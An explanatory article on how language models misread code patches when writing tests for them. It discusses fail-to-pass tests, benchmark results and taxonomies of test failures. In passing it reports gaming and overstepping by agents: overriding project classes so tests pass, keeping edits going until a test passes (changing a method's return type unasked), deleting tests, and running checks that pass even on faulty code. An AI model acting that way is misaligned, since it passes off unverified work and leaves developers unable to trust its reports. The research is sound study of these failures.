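# How language models misread code changes when they write tests for them

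## What a test of a patch must do, and what it means to misread the patch

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write a large share of new software and many of its tests. A test is a short program that runs a piece of software and checks the outcome. Often its purpose is to check whether an edit to existing code, made by a programmer or another model, works. To write that test, a model has to work out how the edit changes the program's behavior. If it gets this wrong, it can still produce valid code in the requested form with a sensible name, and the test may even pass.

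### Patches, diffs and tests

Programmers call such an edit a patch and usually read it as a diff, which lists the removed lines next to the added ones. In the usual format of Git, the most common program for tracking versions of code, a minus sign marks a line found only in the old version, a plus sign marks a line found only in the new one, and a space marks a line found in both.

A diff records an edit to a text, while the semantics of a patch are the difference in the program's behaviour before and after it. A long diff may leave behaviour unchanged, as when someone renames a variable in forty places, and a tiny one can change it a lot. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026), a collection of test-writing tasks from the history of Java projects, shows a patch to the library jcasbin that replaces a single word. The patched method checks whether a text contains a call of the form `eval(...)`.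 The old version used Java's `matches`, which requires the whole text to fit the pattern. The patch replaces it with `find`, which accepts a fit anywhere in the text. For a condition such as `r_act == p_act && eval(p_sub_rule)`, the method therefore returned false before the patch and returns true after it. A reader has to know what `matches` and `find` do in Java to see this change in the diff.

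A unit test runs one small part of a program, often a single method (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result). The test's writer chooses the input and the expected result, which is the output or state that the test asserts. The test passes if the actual result matches the expected one, and fails if it doesn't match or if the program crashes before the test finishes.

Researchers call the source of this judgement the test oracle. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) defines an oracle as whatever determines whether a test should have passed or failed on a given version of the program. Running the test shows only whether it did pass or fail. A failure is a false alarm if the program was right and the expected result was wrong, and a test can pass even though the program has a fault.

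Test writers also measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests executes. Coverage is popular partly because a tool can compute it without a description of what the program should do, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that the tests would catch a bug. Harman and colleagues give the extreme example of a test that runs previously untested lines but only asserts something equivalent to "true is true". The test raises coverage, but no bug could make its assertion fail.

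### The fail-to-pass criterion

For a patch that corrects a fault there is a stricter standard. It comes from Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) for models that write tests. Let R stand for a project's code before the patch, X for the patch, and R ∘ X for the code after it. Running a test s on a version of the code gives a pass or a fail, which they write as exec(s, R) ∈ {P, F}. The test reproduces the fault that X corrects if

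exec(s, R) = F and exec(s, R ∘ X) = P.

This is a fail-to-pass (F → P) test. It fails on the old version, R, and passes on the patched version, R ∘ X, so the failure depends on the lines that the patch changed.

Three other outcomes are possible. A pass-to-pass test (P → P) passes on both versions, so it cannot tell them apart. A fail-to-fail test (F → F) fails even on the correct patch. Its expected result may be wrong, or the test itself may be broken. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classifies both kinds of failure. A pass-to-fail test (P → F) passes on the old program and fails on the patched one. After a bug fix, that usually means the test asserts the old behaviour. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) describes a case in which researchers deliberately altered a program to ignore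 the last string of a sequence, and a model that had only the altered version to test still asserted the original program's result.

SWT-Bench takes its tasks from SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark for repairing code. SWE-bench started from about 90,000 pull requests (changes that developers submit for review) in 12 popular open-source Python projects. Pull requests were kept if the maintainers had accepted them, they resolved a reported issue, and they came with at least one fail-to-pass test from the developers. Mündler and colleagues then dropped 311 tasks on which the developers' own patch did not give reliable results, which left 1,983. The model receives the issue report and the old code but never sees the patch. The patch that the maintainers accepted, called the developer fix, is used only afterwards, as the reference for intended behaviour. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE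 Issues* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in a sister benchmark, TDD-Bench-Verified. TestEvo-Bench is closer to literally testing a patch, because the model gets the code change itself and must write a test that passes on the new version and fails on the old.

A model may submit several tests for one issue. SWT-Bench counts the set as a success if at least one test is fail-to-pass and no test fails on R ∘ X, so a single fail-to-fail test makes the whole set unsuccessful even if another test is fail-to-pass.

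The best single method in that study in 2024 was SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search, edit and run code. With GPT-4 as the model, it reached 18.5% on a subset of 276 issues. Scores have risen a great deal since. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to eight programming languages and in September 2026 reported 65.29% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.47% for GPT-6 Astra, each inside its maker's own coding tool. On SWT-Bench Verified, a Python-only subset, Filippelli and colleagues cite 62.4% and 45.5% for the much smaller GPT-5-mini in two different tools. These scores come from different sets of tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

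Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one test that failed on the old code for 89.12% of the issues, and at least one fail-to-pass test for 79.41%. Its total is lower, at 65.29%, because on 14% of the issues the set of tests included a fail-to-pass test but also ran into some other failure on the corrected code. It seems easier to write a test that fails on faulty code than one that fails for the right reason.

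### One loop, four tests

A misreading alone can make a test wrong, as in this constructed example. The Java method below should add up all the numbers in an array, which is a numbered list of values of one type.

```java
static int sum(int[] a) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < a.length - 1; i++) {
        total += a[i];
    }
    return total;
}
```

The loop visits the positions of the array one after another, starting from 0, and continues as long as the condition in the middle of the `for` line holds. An array of three numbers has the positions 0, 1 and 2. Its length is 3, so the condition `i < a.length - 1` stops the loop after position 1, and the last number never enters the total. The patch corrects the condition:

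```diff
-    for (int i = 0; i < a.length - 1; i++) {
+    for (int i = 0; i < a.length; i++) {
```

A test author who understands this might choose the input {1, 2, 3} and the expected result 6. The test then fails on the old method, which returns 3, and passes on the new one, which returns 6.

A misreading is a wrong belief about what the code or the patch does, held by a model that understands what it should produce. For example, a model may know that it must write a Java test that exposes the fault, but wrongly believe that this patch concerns integers growing too large for their type. The belief is plausible, because methods that add up numbers do suffer from this fault. A Java `int` has 32 bits and can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, according to the Java coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). A sum can easily overflow that range, and SEI warns that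 Java's built-in integer operators give no sign when it does. The value wraps around, and O'Reilly's *What Happens on Overflow?* explains that adding one to the highest positive integer gives the most negative one.

The model could write any of the following tests on the strength of that belief. The table sets them beside the correct one.

| Input | Expected result | Belief about the patch | Before the patch | After the patch | Outcome |
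|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | the loop stopped too early | 3, fails | 6, passes | fail-to-pass |
| {2147483647, 0} | 2147483647 | large integers went wrong | 2147483647, passes | 2147483647, passes | pass-to-pass |
| {2147483647, 1} | 2147483648, as a `long` | large integers went wrong | 2147483647, fails | −2147483648, fails | fail-to-fail |
| {1000000000, 1000000000} | 2000000000 | large integers went wrong | 1000000000, fails | 2000000000, passes | fail-to-pass |

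With {2147483647, 0}, the model checks that the loop can add the largest possible `int` correctly. Both versions do, because the number the old loop skips is zero. With {2147483647, 1}, the total is too large for an `int`, so the model writes the expected result as a `long`, Java's 64-bit type. The old loop skips the 1 and returns 2147483647. The new loop adds it, and the total wraps around to −2147483648. With {1000000000, 1000000000}, the model chooses a large total that still fits in an `int`. The old loop drops half of it, so the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one.

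For an array with elements a₁ to aₙ, the old method returns a₁ + … + aₙ₋₁ and the new one returns a₁ + … + aₙ. The results differ by aₙ, so they are unequal exactly when the last element is not zero, even if the sums wrap around. (For an empty array, both versions return 0.) The input {2147483647, 0} ends in zero, so no expected result could make the test distinguish the two versions. The input {2147483647, 1} does distinguish them, but the model gave the wrong expected result. The input {1000000000, 1000000000} also distinguishes them, though the model chose it without identifying the condition that makes it work.

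The same misreading has thus led to a useless test, a harmful one and an accidentally good one, so the outcome of a single test doesn't show whether the model understood the patch. The model misreads the patch in the same way throughout, but SWT-Bench's rule counts a success if it submits only the tests on {2147483647, 0} and {1000000000, 1000000000}, and a failure if it adds the one on {2147483647, 1}.

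Coverage does not help either. SWT-Bench also reports change coverage, the share of the executable lines removed or added by the patch that the new tests run. The loop patch removes one line and adds one. Each of the four tests runs the removed line in the old version and the added line in the new one, so change coverage is 2/2, or 100%, in every row of the table. Real tests show a weaker form of the same pattern. When Claude Opus 5 failed to reproduce an issue in Multi-SWT-Bench, its tests still covered 37.35% of the changed lines on average, compared with 58.93% when it succeeded. Kusama and colleagues conclude that capturing the behavioural difference remains a bottleneck even after a test has reached the changed code.

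Pass-to-pass tests are common in practice. On TestEvo-Bench in July 2026, four combinations of a coding tool with Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote tests for given code changes, and between 17.4% and 19.9% of those tests also passed on the old version. At most 0.4% compiled but failed on the new version. A likely reason is that a coding agent can run its test on the new code and revise it until it passes, whereas comparing with the old code takes a separate step. Wang and colleagues caution that a test that passes on both versions does not guarantee that the agent noticed the difference. It also does not prove that the agent missed it, since an agent may understand a patch and still pick an input, such as one with a trailing zero, that gives the same result on both versions.

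### What people use these tests for

The most direct use of such tests is to check a fix. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent with GPT-4 write both fixes and tests, and kept a fix only if every generated test passed with the fix in place. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share without the filter, but the filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes. How well such a filter works depends on its tests. If the test on {2147483647, 0} were the only one, the filter would keep a patch that changes nothing.

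The test on {2147483647, 1} does a different kind of damage by rejecting the correct repair. An agent that keeps editing until its test passes might well change the method to return a `long`, which nobody asked for and which could break code that relies on an `int`. There is often no simple way to notice the bad test in time. Before a trusted fix exists, the only part of the fail-to-pass criterion that can be checked is whether the test fails on the old code, and this test does.

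Agents also run their own checks while they repair code, and a check can pass even if the bug remains. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a bug in how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent edits the routine and tests that the output is text. The test passes, but it would have passed on the faulty code too. In the paper's July 2026 experiment with gpt-5.6-sol, 46.0% of the passing checks that could be compared across versions gave no information about whether the bug was gone.

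Tests also guard against regressions, which are later changes that break something that used to work. A fail-to-pass test that stays in the project will fail again if the old fault returns. The lucky test on {1000000000, 1000000000} would also fail, but if it has a name like `testLargeTotals`, a developer may start looking for the cause in the wrong place.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this to changes still under review. It generates tests that pass on the version before a proposed change and fail on the change itself. Here the test writer hopes for a pass-to-fail result, which raises an alarm because it may reveal a new bug, but it may equally show that the change did exactly what its author wanted. For example, a test that expects 3 for {1, 2, 3} would raise a false alarm over the loop patch. Of 41 alarms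 that the team took to engineers in the autumn of 2025, the engineers confirmed 8 as real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures in production.

The most demanding use of a test is choosing among several candidate patches for the same fault, because the test must then correctly pass or fail code its author has never seen. Someone could also repair the loop method by leaving the loop alone and adding the last element after it. That patch returns 6 for {1, 2, 3}, so it passes even the correct test, but it crashes on an empty array, for which the old method returned 0.

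*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model-written tests misjudge patches by running them against 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks. In October 2026, GPT-5.6-sol met the fail-to-pass criterion on 59.29% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct candidate and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.21% of the tasks, the best result among the 12 configurations compared. One of its fail-to-pass tests was for a setting in the web server Caddy that lists network addresses. The test ignored the order of the addresses, which the project's official tests check, and required an error for an empty list, which the issue report did not mention. It rejected 66.2% of the incorrect patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

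## Telling a misreading from other kinds of failure

A model's test may fail to distinguish the old code from the new for reasons other than a misreading of the change. The model may have ignored the prompt or misunderstood the written description of the problem, or the test may not compile or run. These failures need different remedies. A list of the project's classes helps a model that keeps calling nonexistent methods, but not one that mistakes the loop patch for an integer overflow fix.

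### Four failures and the evidence for each

Suppose a model receives the loop patch and must write a fail-to-pass test. If it returns a rewritten `sum` method or a test of some other method, it has ignored the instruction. A reader can usually see this by comparing the output with the prompt.

Some failures look like misreadings but have other causes. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) examined why agents that had to deliver a bug fix together with a test sometimes left out the test. The main cause was that the agent had written a test and removed it before finishing. In 77% of these cases it had treated the test as a temporary aid for checking the fix, and in 23% it had given up on repairing a broken test. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that models sometimes responded to errors in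 a test by adding unrequested classes that overrode the project's own. A test of `sum` that defines its own `sum` may well pass, but the result has nothing to do with the patch.

When a test does not compile, the error message identifies the problem. *BreakGuard* (2026) used model-written tests to detect library updates that break programs relying on them. In the best configuration, with Qwen3-coder and a single attempt per test, only 33.5% of the tests compiled. Undefined symbols caused 62% of the compilation failures that the researchers analysed, and undefined packages caused another 22%. These errors suggest that the model lacked information about the project's contents, but they are little evidence of whether it understood what the code does.

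To find a misunderstood requirement, a reader has to compare the test with the written description. If the issue report specifies 0 for an empty array and the test expects an exception, the model has misunderstood the report. This comparison only works if the report covers the point, because an agent can follow an incomplete requirement exactly and still write an inadequate test. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) measured agents' tests with mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change each. A good test should fail on them. Of the tests that passed on the correct program but missed some mutants, 90–99% fell short where the requirement left the setup ambiguous or the expected outcome unstated. In 25 scenarios from a software kit for the Algorand blockchain, the requirement listed a few fields of a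 response, but the reference test compared the whole response. Only 9 of the 320 passing tests caught every mutant.

A failure is a misreading of the code if the test runs, addresses the task and agrees with the written requirement, but depends on a false claim about how the code behaves. For example, the test on {2147483647, 0} makes sense only if the old loop mishandles large integers. A developer can identify that claim and disprove it by running the old method.

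For a failure to count as a misreading, the model must also have seen the code change. In an experiment from *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation* (2025), GPT-4o wrote a test about integer arithmetic for a fix that concerned repeated text patterns. This was not a misreading, because the model had received only the message "fix #7252" and none of the code.

### When most tests never run

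A study shows little about misreadings if most of the generated tests don't run. *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation* (Haratian, Akar and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with EvoSuite, an older tool that uses evolutionary search instead of a language model. EvoSuite varies and recombines tests to execute as many of a program's branches as possible.

The researchers collected 353 accepted pull requests from eight Apache Java libraries. For each changed file, GPT-4o received the diff, the full source file and the existing tests, and had one attempt. EvoSuite ran on the version after the change, with a limit of two minutes per class. EvoSuite produced at least one fail-to-pass test for 36% of the pull requests, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

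The difference comes almost entirely from unusable tests. The researchers recorded an error for 63% of the pull requests with GPT-4o and 2% with EvoSuite. Many of these errors were compilation failures, but the category also includes cases in which every test failed when run and a few in which the researchers' software could not extract a test from the model's answer. Without the errors, the success rates are 34% for GPT-4o and 37% for EvoSuite.

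For another 24% of the pull requests, GPT-4o's tests ran but did not distinguish the two versions. A misreading would produce this result, but the result alone does not show how many misreadings there were. Haratian and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4o did not always follow the instruction to concentrate on the change, perhaps because the full source file dominated the prompt. In many other cases, most of the tests had crashed and only a few harmless ones were left to run.

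EvoSuite's success is instructive too. It had no access to the diff and formed no view of what the change was for. It tends to write tests that confirm what a program currently does, so a test generated on the new version will fail on the old one whenever it happens to touch something that changed. This is the accidental success of the test on {1000000000, 1000000000}, repeated across more than a third of the pull requests. (The scoring was generous: a test also counted as fail-to-pass if it failed to compile on the old version because it called a method that the pull request had added.)

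The GPT-4o result is dated, although simple prompting still often produces unusable tests. In January 2026, *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* reported that about 40–50% of tests from a plain prompt were usable. In October, *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reported that 10.0% of generated tests failed to compile, 9.7% failed to execute, and another 7.5% were only placeholders. One fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, accounted for 58.6% of the excluded outputs. The studies used different tasks, so their numbers do not show a trend. Agents that can compile a test, read the error and try again should have even fewer of these failures. Their remaining errors are more likely to concern the input or the expected result.

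### Cai and colleagues: 185 failed tests, sorted by cause

The most detailed attempt to sort such errors is a September 2026 study of bug repair. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that pairs each faulty program with the developers' fix and tests. The models were competitive when the experiments began in November 2025 but are no longer among the strongest.

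Each model had to recognise the tests that expose a bug, predict which lines those tests execute, and write new tests. For the last task, it received the faulty functions and the existing tests that exposed the bug. It had to write a patch, then one or more additional tests that would fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not compile or run anything, and it never saw the developer's fix. The study therefore shows how well models understood a fault and the repair it needed, which is close to, but not the same as, how well they understand a finished patch.

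Cai and colleagues ran each test on the faulty program, on the developer fix and on the model's own patch. They called a test valid if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the developer fix. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests, 30.5% were valid, compared with 34.6% of DeepSeek-R1's and 48.4% of GPT-5's.

These are shares of tests, not of bugs. Claude wrote 2,102 tests, DeepSeek 1,369 and GPT-5 only 591, so GPT-5 must have written none for at least 241 of the 832 bugs. A larger share of GPT-5's tests were valid, but Claude wrote more valid tests overall, roughly 640 to GPT-5's 290.

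Two of the researchers inspected a random sample of 269 tests to find out what had gone wrong, and labelled 185 failures. The table lists their categories with the outcomes that define them. "Any" means the definition doesn't depend on the outcome for that version.

| Faulty program | Developer fix | Model's own patch | Category | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not compile | any | any | six kinds of compilation failure | 64 |
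| any | fails | any | wrong expected output | 31 |
| any | fails | any | wrong expectation about an exception | 3 |
| fails | fails | fails or does not compile | runtime failure unrelated to the bug | 8 |
| fails | fails | passes | test fits only the model's own patch | 9 |
| passes | passes | any | input lacks a condition that triggers the bug | 46 |
| passes | passes | any | test never reaches the faulty code | 7 |
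| passes | passes | any | assertion too weak to notice the bug | 3 |
| fails | passes | passes, but the patch fails the developers' tests | test covers only part of the fix | 13 |
| any | any | any | other | 1 |

When a test fails on the developer fix, running it on the model's own patch helps show why. If the test fails there too, its setup may be at fault. If it passes there, the model has made the same mistake in the patch and in the test. The researchers had to read each pass-to-pass test to see whether the problem was in the input, the path through the code or the assertion. Although the 13 partial tests meet the fail-to-pass criterion, the researchers labelled them as failures because each tested only part of what the bug or its fix affected, and the model's incomplete patch passed them.

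Cai and colleagues call all 185 cases "understanding hallucinations", but some may not involve misunderstanding the bug. They count any test that fails to expose the bug or disagrees with the developer fix, so a forgotten import counts as a failure of understanding. The 64 compilation failures include 22 missing imports or dependencies, 13 references to things that don't exist, 10 duplicate declarations and 7 tests that lacked the method declaration around their statements. For the bug JacksonDatabind-97, Claude marked its test with the label `@Test`, which the surrounding test code did not recognise, but it might still have understood the bug. The researchers trace many of these errors to missing knowledge of the project, from which the models had seen only a few functions.

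Removing the 64 cases leaves 121. The single case under "other" is also a compilation failure, because DeepSeek declared a static class inside a method, which Java does not allow. Removing that case and the 8 runtime failures unrelated to the bug leaves 112. Of these, 46 (41%) lacked a triggering condition and 31 (28%) expected the wrong output. In one of the 46, Claude tested a comparison method only on pairs that included a null value, which the faulty version already handled correctly.

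The correction also changes the comparison between the models, because compilation failures made up almost half of GPT-5's labelled failures but less than a quarter of Claude's. It lowers the share of sampled tests counted as failures from 78% to 55% for Claude, from 69% to 38% for DeepSeek and from 59% to 31% for GPT-5. The samples are small, at about 90 tests per model, but the compilation errors seem to have made GPT-5's advantage look smaller than it is.

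Each of the 112 tests may reflect a misreading, but none is confirmed. A model may understand a bug and still choose a poor input or work out the result incorrectly. Some of the 64 tests that never compiled, and so could not be run, may also contain misreadings.

The judgement is hard enough that the researchers often disagreed about what had gone wrong, even with the code, the developer fix and all the test results in front of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always give the same label and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Their initial kappa was 0.82 for faults in the patches but only 0.49 for the labels on tests and line predictions, and they settled those conflicts in discussions with two more experienced colleagues.

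Looking at the model's patch instead does not help much, because a model can get the patch right and the tests wrong for the same bug, or the reverse. When the patch passed all the developers' tests, between 45.7% and 67.7% of the accompanying new tests were invalid, depending on the model. When the patch failed, between 25.8% and 42.7% of the new tests were valid. Tests were still more often valid alongside patches that passed.

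### A classification with no class for misread code

In November 2026, Filippelli and colleagues sorted failures in a different setting. They ran two tools on SWT-Bench Verified. One, OpenHands, is a general platform for coding agents. The other, AssertFlip, has the model write a test that passes on the faulty code, then reverses the assertion so that the test fails on that code. They ran each tool with GPT-4o-mini and with GPT-5-mini, chosen as lightweight models.

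Three of the researchers labelled 435 failing tests and grouped the labels into three classes.

| Tool and model | Tests generated | Tests that failed | Mechanical failure | Misimplementation | Requirement misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertFlip, GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 28 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| AssertFlip, GPT-5-mini | 263 | 45 | 20 | 21 | 4 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o-mini | 196 | 180 | 127 | 49 | 4 |
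| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 464 | 182 | 101 | 70 | 11 |
| Total | 994 | 435 | 258 | 158 | 19 |

Mechanical failures are mostly errors in the test environment (120) and wrong calls to a library (101). The rest are outputs in an unexpected format (26), missing tests (7) and wrong file names (4). One issue in the web framework Django concerned a crash that occurs when a database table's name is also an SQL keyword. The generated test used such a table without creating it, so it crashed because the table was missing rather than because of the reported bug.

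In a misimplementation, the test runs but checks the bug badly. It may follow steps that do not lead to the bug (65), assert the wrong thing (58), or supply the wrong input or an unsuitable stand-in for a real object (35). For example, one issue in the astronomy library Astropy was about an error raised while identifying a file's format. The model treated an empty list of formats as the correct result and asserted that, although the issue also involved other file types.

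The smallest class, requirement misunderstanding, covers overlooked edge cases (13) and misinterpreted descriptions of what a function should do (6). For another Django issue, the test did not meet a requirement to use the framework's migrations library, which manages changes to a database's structure.

Most of the percentages in the study are shares of the 994 generated tests, not of the 435 failures, so they are easy to misread. Environment errors, for example, are listed as 12.1% but make up 27.6% of the failures. In the text, mechanical failures and misimplementations together account for 30.0% of all generated tests, but the counts in the study's table add up to 416 of 994, or 41.9%.

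The failure rates exclude issues for which a tool produced no test. Only 17.1% of the tests from AssertFlip with GPT-5-mini fail, but it solves just 45.5% of the benchmark, probably in large part because it produces fewer tests. The totals also depend heavily on the weakest combination of tool and model, OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini, which failed on 180 of its 196 tests and caused 81 of the 120 environment errors.

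None of the three classes is reserved for misread code, and such cases appear in all of them. In an issue from the mathematics library SymPy, the model did not allow for the method under test returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The researchers classed this wrong belief about the code's behavior as a wrong library call, and therefore as a mechanical failure. They classed a case from the plotting library Matplotlib as requirement misunderstanding, though there too the model was wrong about the code, because it overlooked that a shared reference was a shallow copy (a copy that still shares its inner objects with the original).

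The clearest misreading in the study is in a test by GPT-4o-mini. The Django method `reduce` combines one pair of database operations at a time. The test called it once and checked that the result included the changes from two separate operations. GPT-5-mini's test worked. It used a different class, which takes the whole list of operations and repeats the step as often as necessary.

The 19 requirement misunderstandings therefore don't measure how often models misunderstand something. The researchers' almost perfect agreement on their labels (kappa = 0.953) shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but the labels were not meant to isolate misreadings.

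An early failure can also hide a later one. Failures were less common with GPT-5-mini than with GPT-4o-mini, but requirement misunderstandings rose from 0 to 1.5% of the tests with AssertFlip and from 2.0% to 2.4% with OpenHands. These numbers are very small, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the stronger model is worse at understanding requirements. On the issue about the migrations library, GPT-4o-mini's test stopped at a missing module before the requirement could matter. GPT-5-mini's test got past that point and then failed on the requirement.

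### Why a test result cannot prove a misreading

A pass-to-pass test can come from a misreading or, as with a trailing zero in the loop example, from a poor choice of input by a model that understands the patch. Three categories in Cai and colleagues' table also share the same pair of outcomes. More runs can narrow down the cause. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* reran failing tests on the original program and checked whether they had executed the changed code, which separates malformed tests from tests that assert the old behaviour. But the results are the same whether a model asserts the old behaviour because it overlooked the change or because it noticed the change and took it for a mistake.

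A record of the agent's work can help distinguish a misreading from other failures. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs in interactive software and fix them, used GPT-5.6 Luna to read what 14 agents had done and judge how far each got. On average, the agents reached the feature containing the bug in 75.4% of attempts, identified the faulty behaviour in 50.0%, identified the cause in 43.8%, and produced a fix that passed the test for the bug in 41.0%. The largest drop was between reaching the feature and identifying the faulty behaviour, because agents often opened the right feature but never performed the action that exposes the bug. A final score would not distinguish these attempts from those in which the agent saw the bug but misjudged its cause.

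The most direct evidence of a misreading is the reason the model gives for its test. If it submits the test on {2147483647, 0} with the comment that the patch prevents an overflow, a forgotten detail about the last element is no longer the most likely explanation. The clearest published case comes from program repair, not test writing. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the Java library Jackson, in which a method returns a piece of stored text, called the current segment, without first checking whether it is null (absent). The repair system ThinkRepair, running on the model CodeLlama 13B, generated the explanation that the method should not return the current segment at all in this situation, but returning it is correct as long as it exists.

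ThinkRepair found the right line but misidentified the fault, much like a model that mistakes the corrected loop bound for an overflow. Its patch was wrong. A second system, ReInFix with GPT-4o, identified the missing null check and repaired the bug correctly. Both patches passed every available test, so only the explanations gave a developer a reason to distrust ThinkRepair's patch.

In that study, two annotators, with a third for disputed cases, judged 1,217 of 1,756 explanations (69.3%) from three repair systems to be incorrect. The share ranged from 57.1% for ReInFix to 87.5% for ThinkRepair. All three systems ran on CodeLlama 13B or GPT-4o, so these rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

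A model's explanation is just more generated text, and it may not reflect what led to the code. Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested how firmly models held to their explanations. They rewrote each faulty program in two ways, so that some versions kept the bug and others had a different one. They asked the same model to explain how to fix each version, and then whether that explanation also applied to the original program. It should apply only if the bug is the same. The models broke this rule in about 10% of their answers where the original explanation was correct, and in about 73% where it was incorrect. Many of the wrong explanations therefore came from models that contradicted themselves when the code looked different, which hardly amounts to a settled belief about the bug. In other cases the model gave the same wrong explanation every time, which fits a misreading much better.

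## How models read changed code, and where the reading fails

A computer runs the loop from the earlier example one instruction at a time, whatever the method is for. A language model that has only the text must predict the result. It can write out the value of each variable step by step before it answers, which comes close to tracing the program by hand. It can also answer immediately, based on what similar code usually does. Most code does what it appears to do, so the quick answer is often right.

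The quick answer is most likely to go wrong on small edits. If a programmer changes `i < a.length` to `i <= a.length` in the corrected loop, the method crashes on every array because it tries to read past the end. The two versions differ by only one character, so a reader who goes by the general look of the code sees almost the same text.

Training can make models better at tracing code. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on step-by-step records of running programs, including more than 120 million Python functions. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), models learned to describe in words how a program runs, even when they had just written it, and this improved their results in competitive programming.

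A model can get better at tracing code without getting better at repairing software. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment with a smaller version of Code World Model. Adding the execution records raised the model's accuracy on CRUXEval, a benchmark in which models predict the output of short Python functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%. But its score on a set of real repair tasks from SWE-bench went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

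### How well newer models trace a program

Large models no longer have much trouble with short, simple programs. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (October 2026) found that models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made very few mistakes on a bank of code-tracing questions for beginners.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from the same month, set harder questions. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems, and the models could not run any code. Each case has four tasks. The model predicts the program's output for one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a longer run. For the longer run, it also predicts the values of chosen variables at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ends. In one case, the correct output is 9 for the short run's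 five-digit input and 251502 for the longer run's 1,002-digit input.

| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
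| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning before answering matters more here than the choice between these two models. The length of the run also seems to matter. Across 2,397 pairs of Python predictions with identical code, the answer was right only on the shorter input in 528 pairs and only on the longer input in 147. A longer input can also lead to different branches, larger numbers and a longer answer, so run length may not be the only cause. On the hardest program, a routine from the network-analysis library NetworkX, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 120 tasks and every other setting solved none.

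A test writer is in a better position than these scores suggest, because the writer can choose a simple input. The short array {1, 2, 3} is enough to expose the loop patch. But the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests. If each expected result independently had a 93% chance of being right, a set of ten would be entirely right only 48% of the time. An agent that can run the code doesn't have to predict its output, but if the code is faulty, copying that output can put a wrong expected result in the test.

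High benchmark scores can also drop when the inputs or the code change. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested models on 684 functions from CRUXEval, with ten new inputs for each. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% on the benchmark's own inputs to 79.6% on the new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at about 99%. When the researchers kept the inputs but rewrote the functions without changing their behaviour, GPT-5.2 dropped to 76.4% and Gemini 3 Pro only to 95.8%.

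Default settings may explain part of GPT-5.2's weakness. Spiess and colleagues ran each commercial model with its defaults, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, this model's default reasoning effort is "none". The 79.6% figure therefore probably comes from a model that answered without reasoning first.

The 99.1% still needs explaining. The researchers also tried a reworded prompt that told the models to track types and report any exception. GPT-5.2 then lost its advantage on the original questions, scoring 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. CRUXEval dates from 2024, and a model that had seen its questions in training could show this pattern.

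### Branches

Models also find programs harder to trace when a run involves many decisions, such as checking an `if` or whether a loop should continue. Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models, many of them small, and average accuracy was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision and 33.7% for runs with 28 or more. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline. The number of decisions in a run seems to be what matters, since *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* found no consistent link between errors and the number of branches in the code itself.

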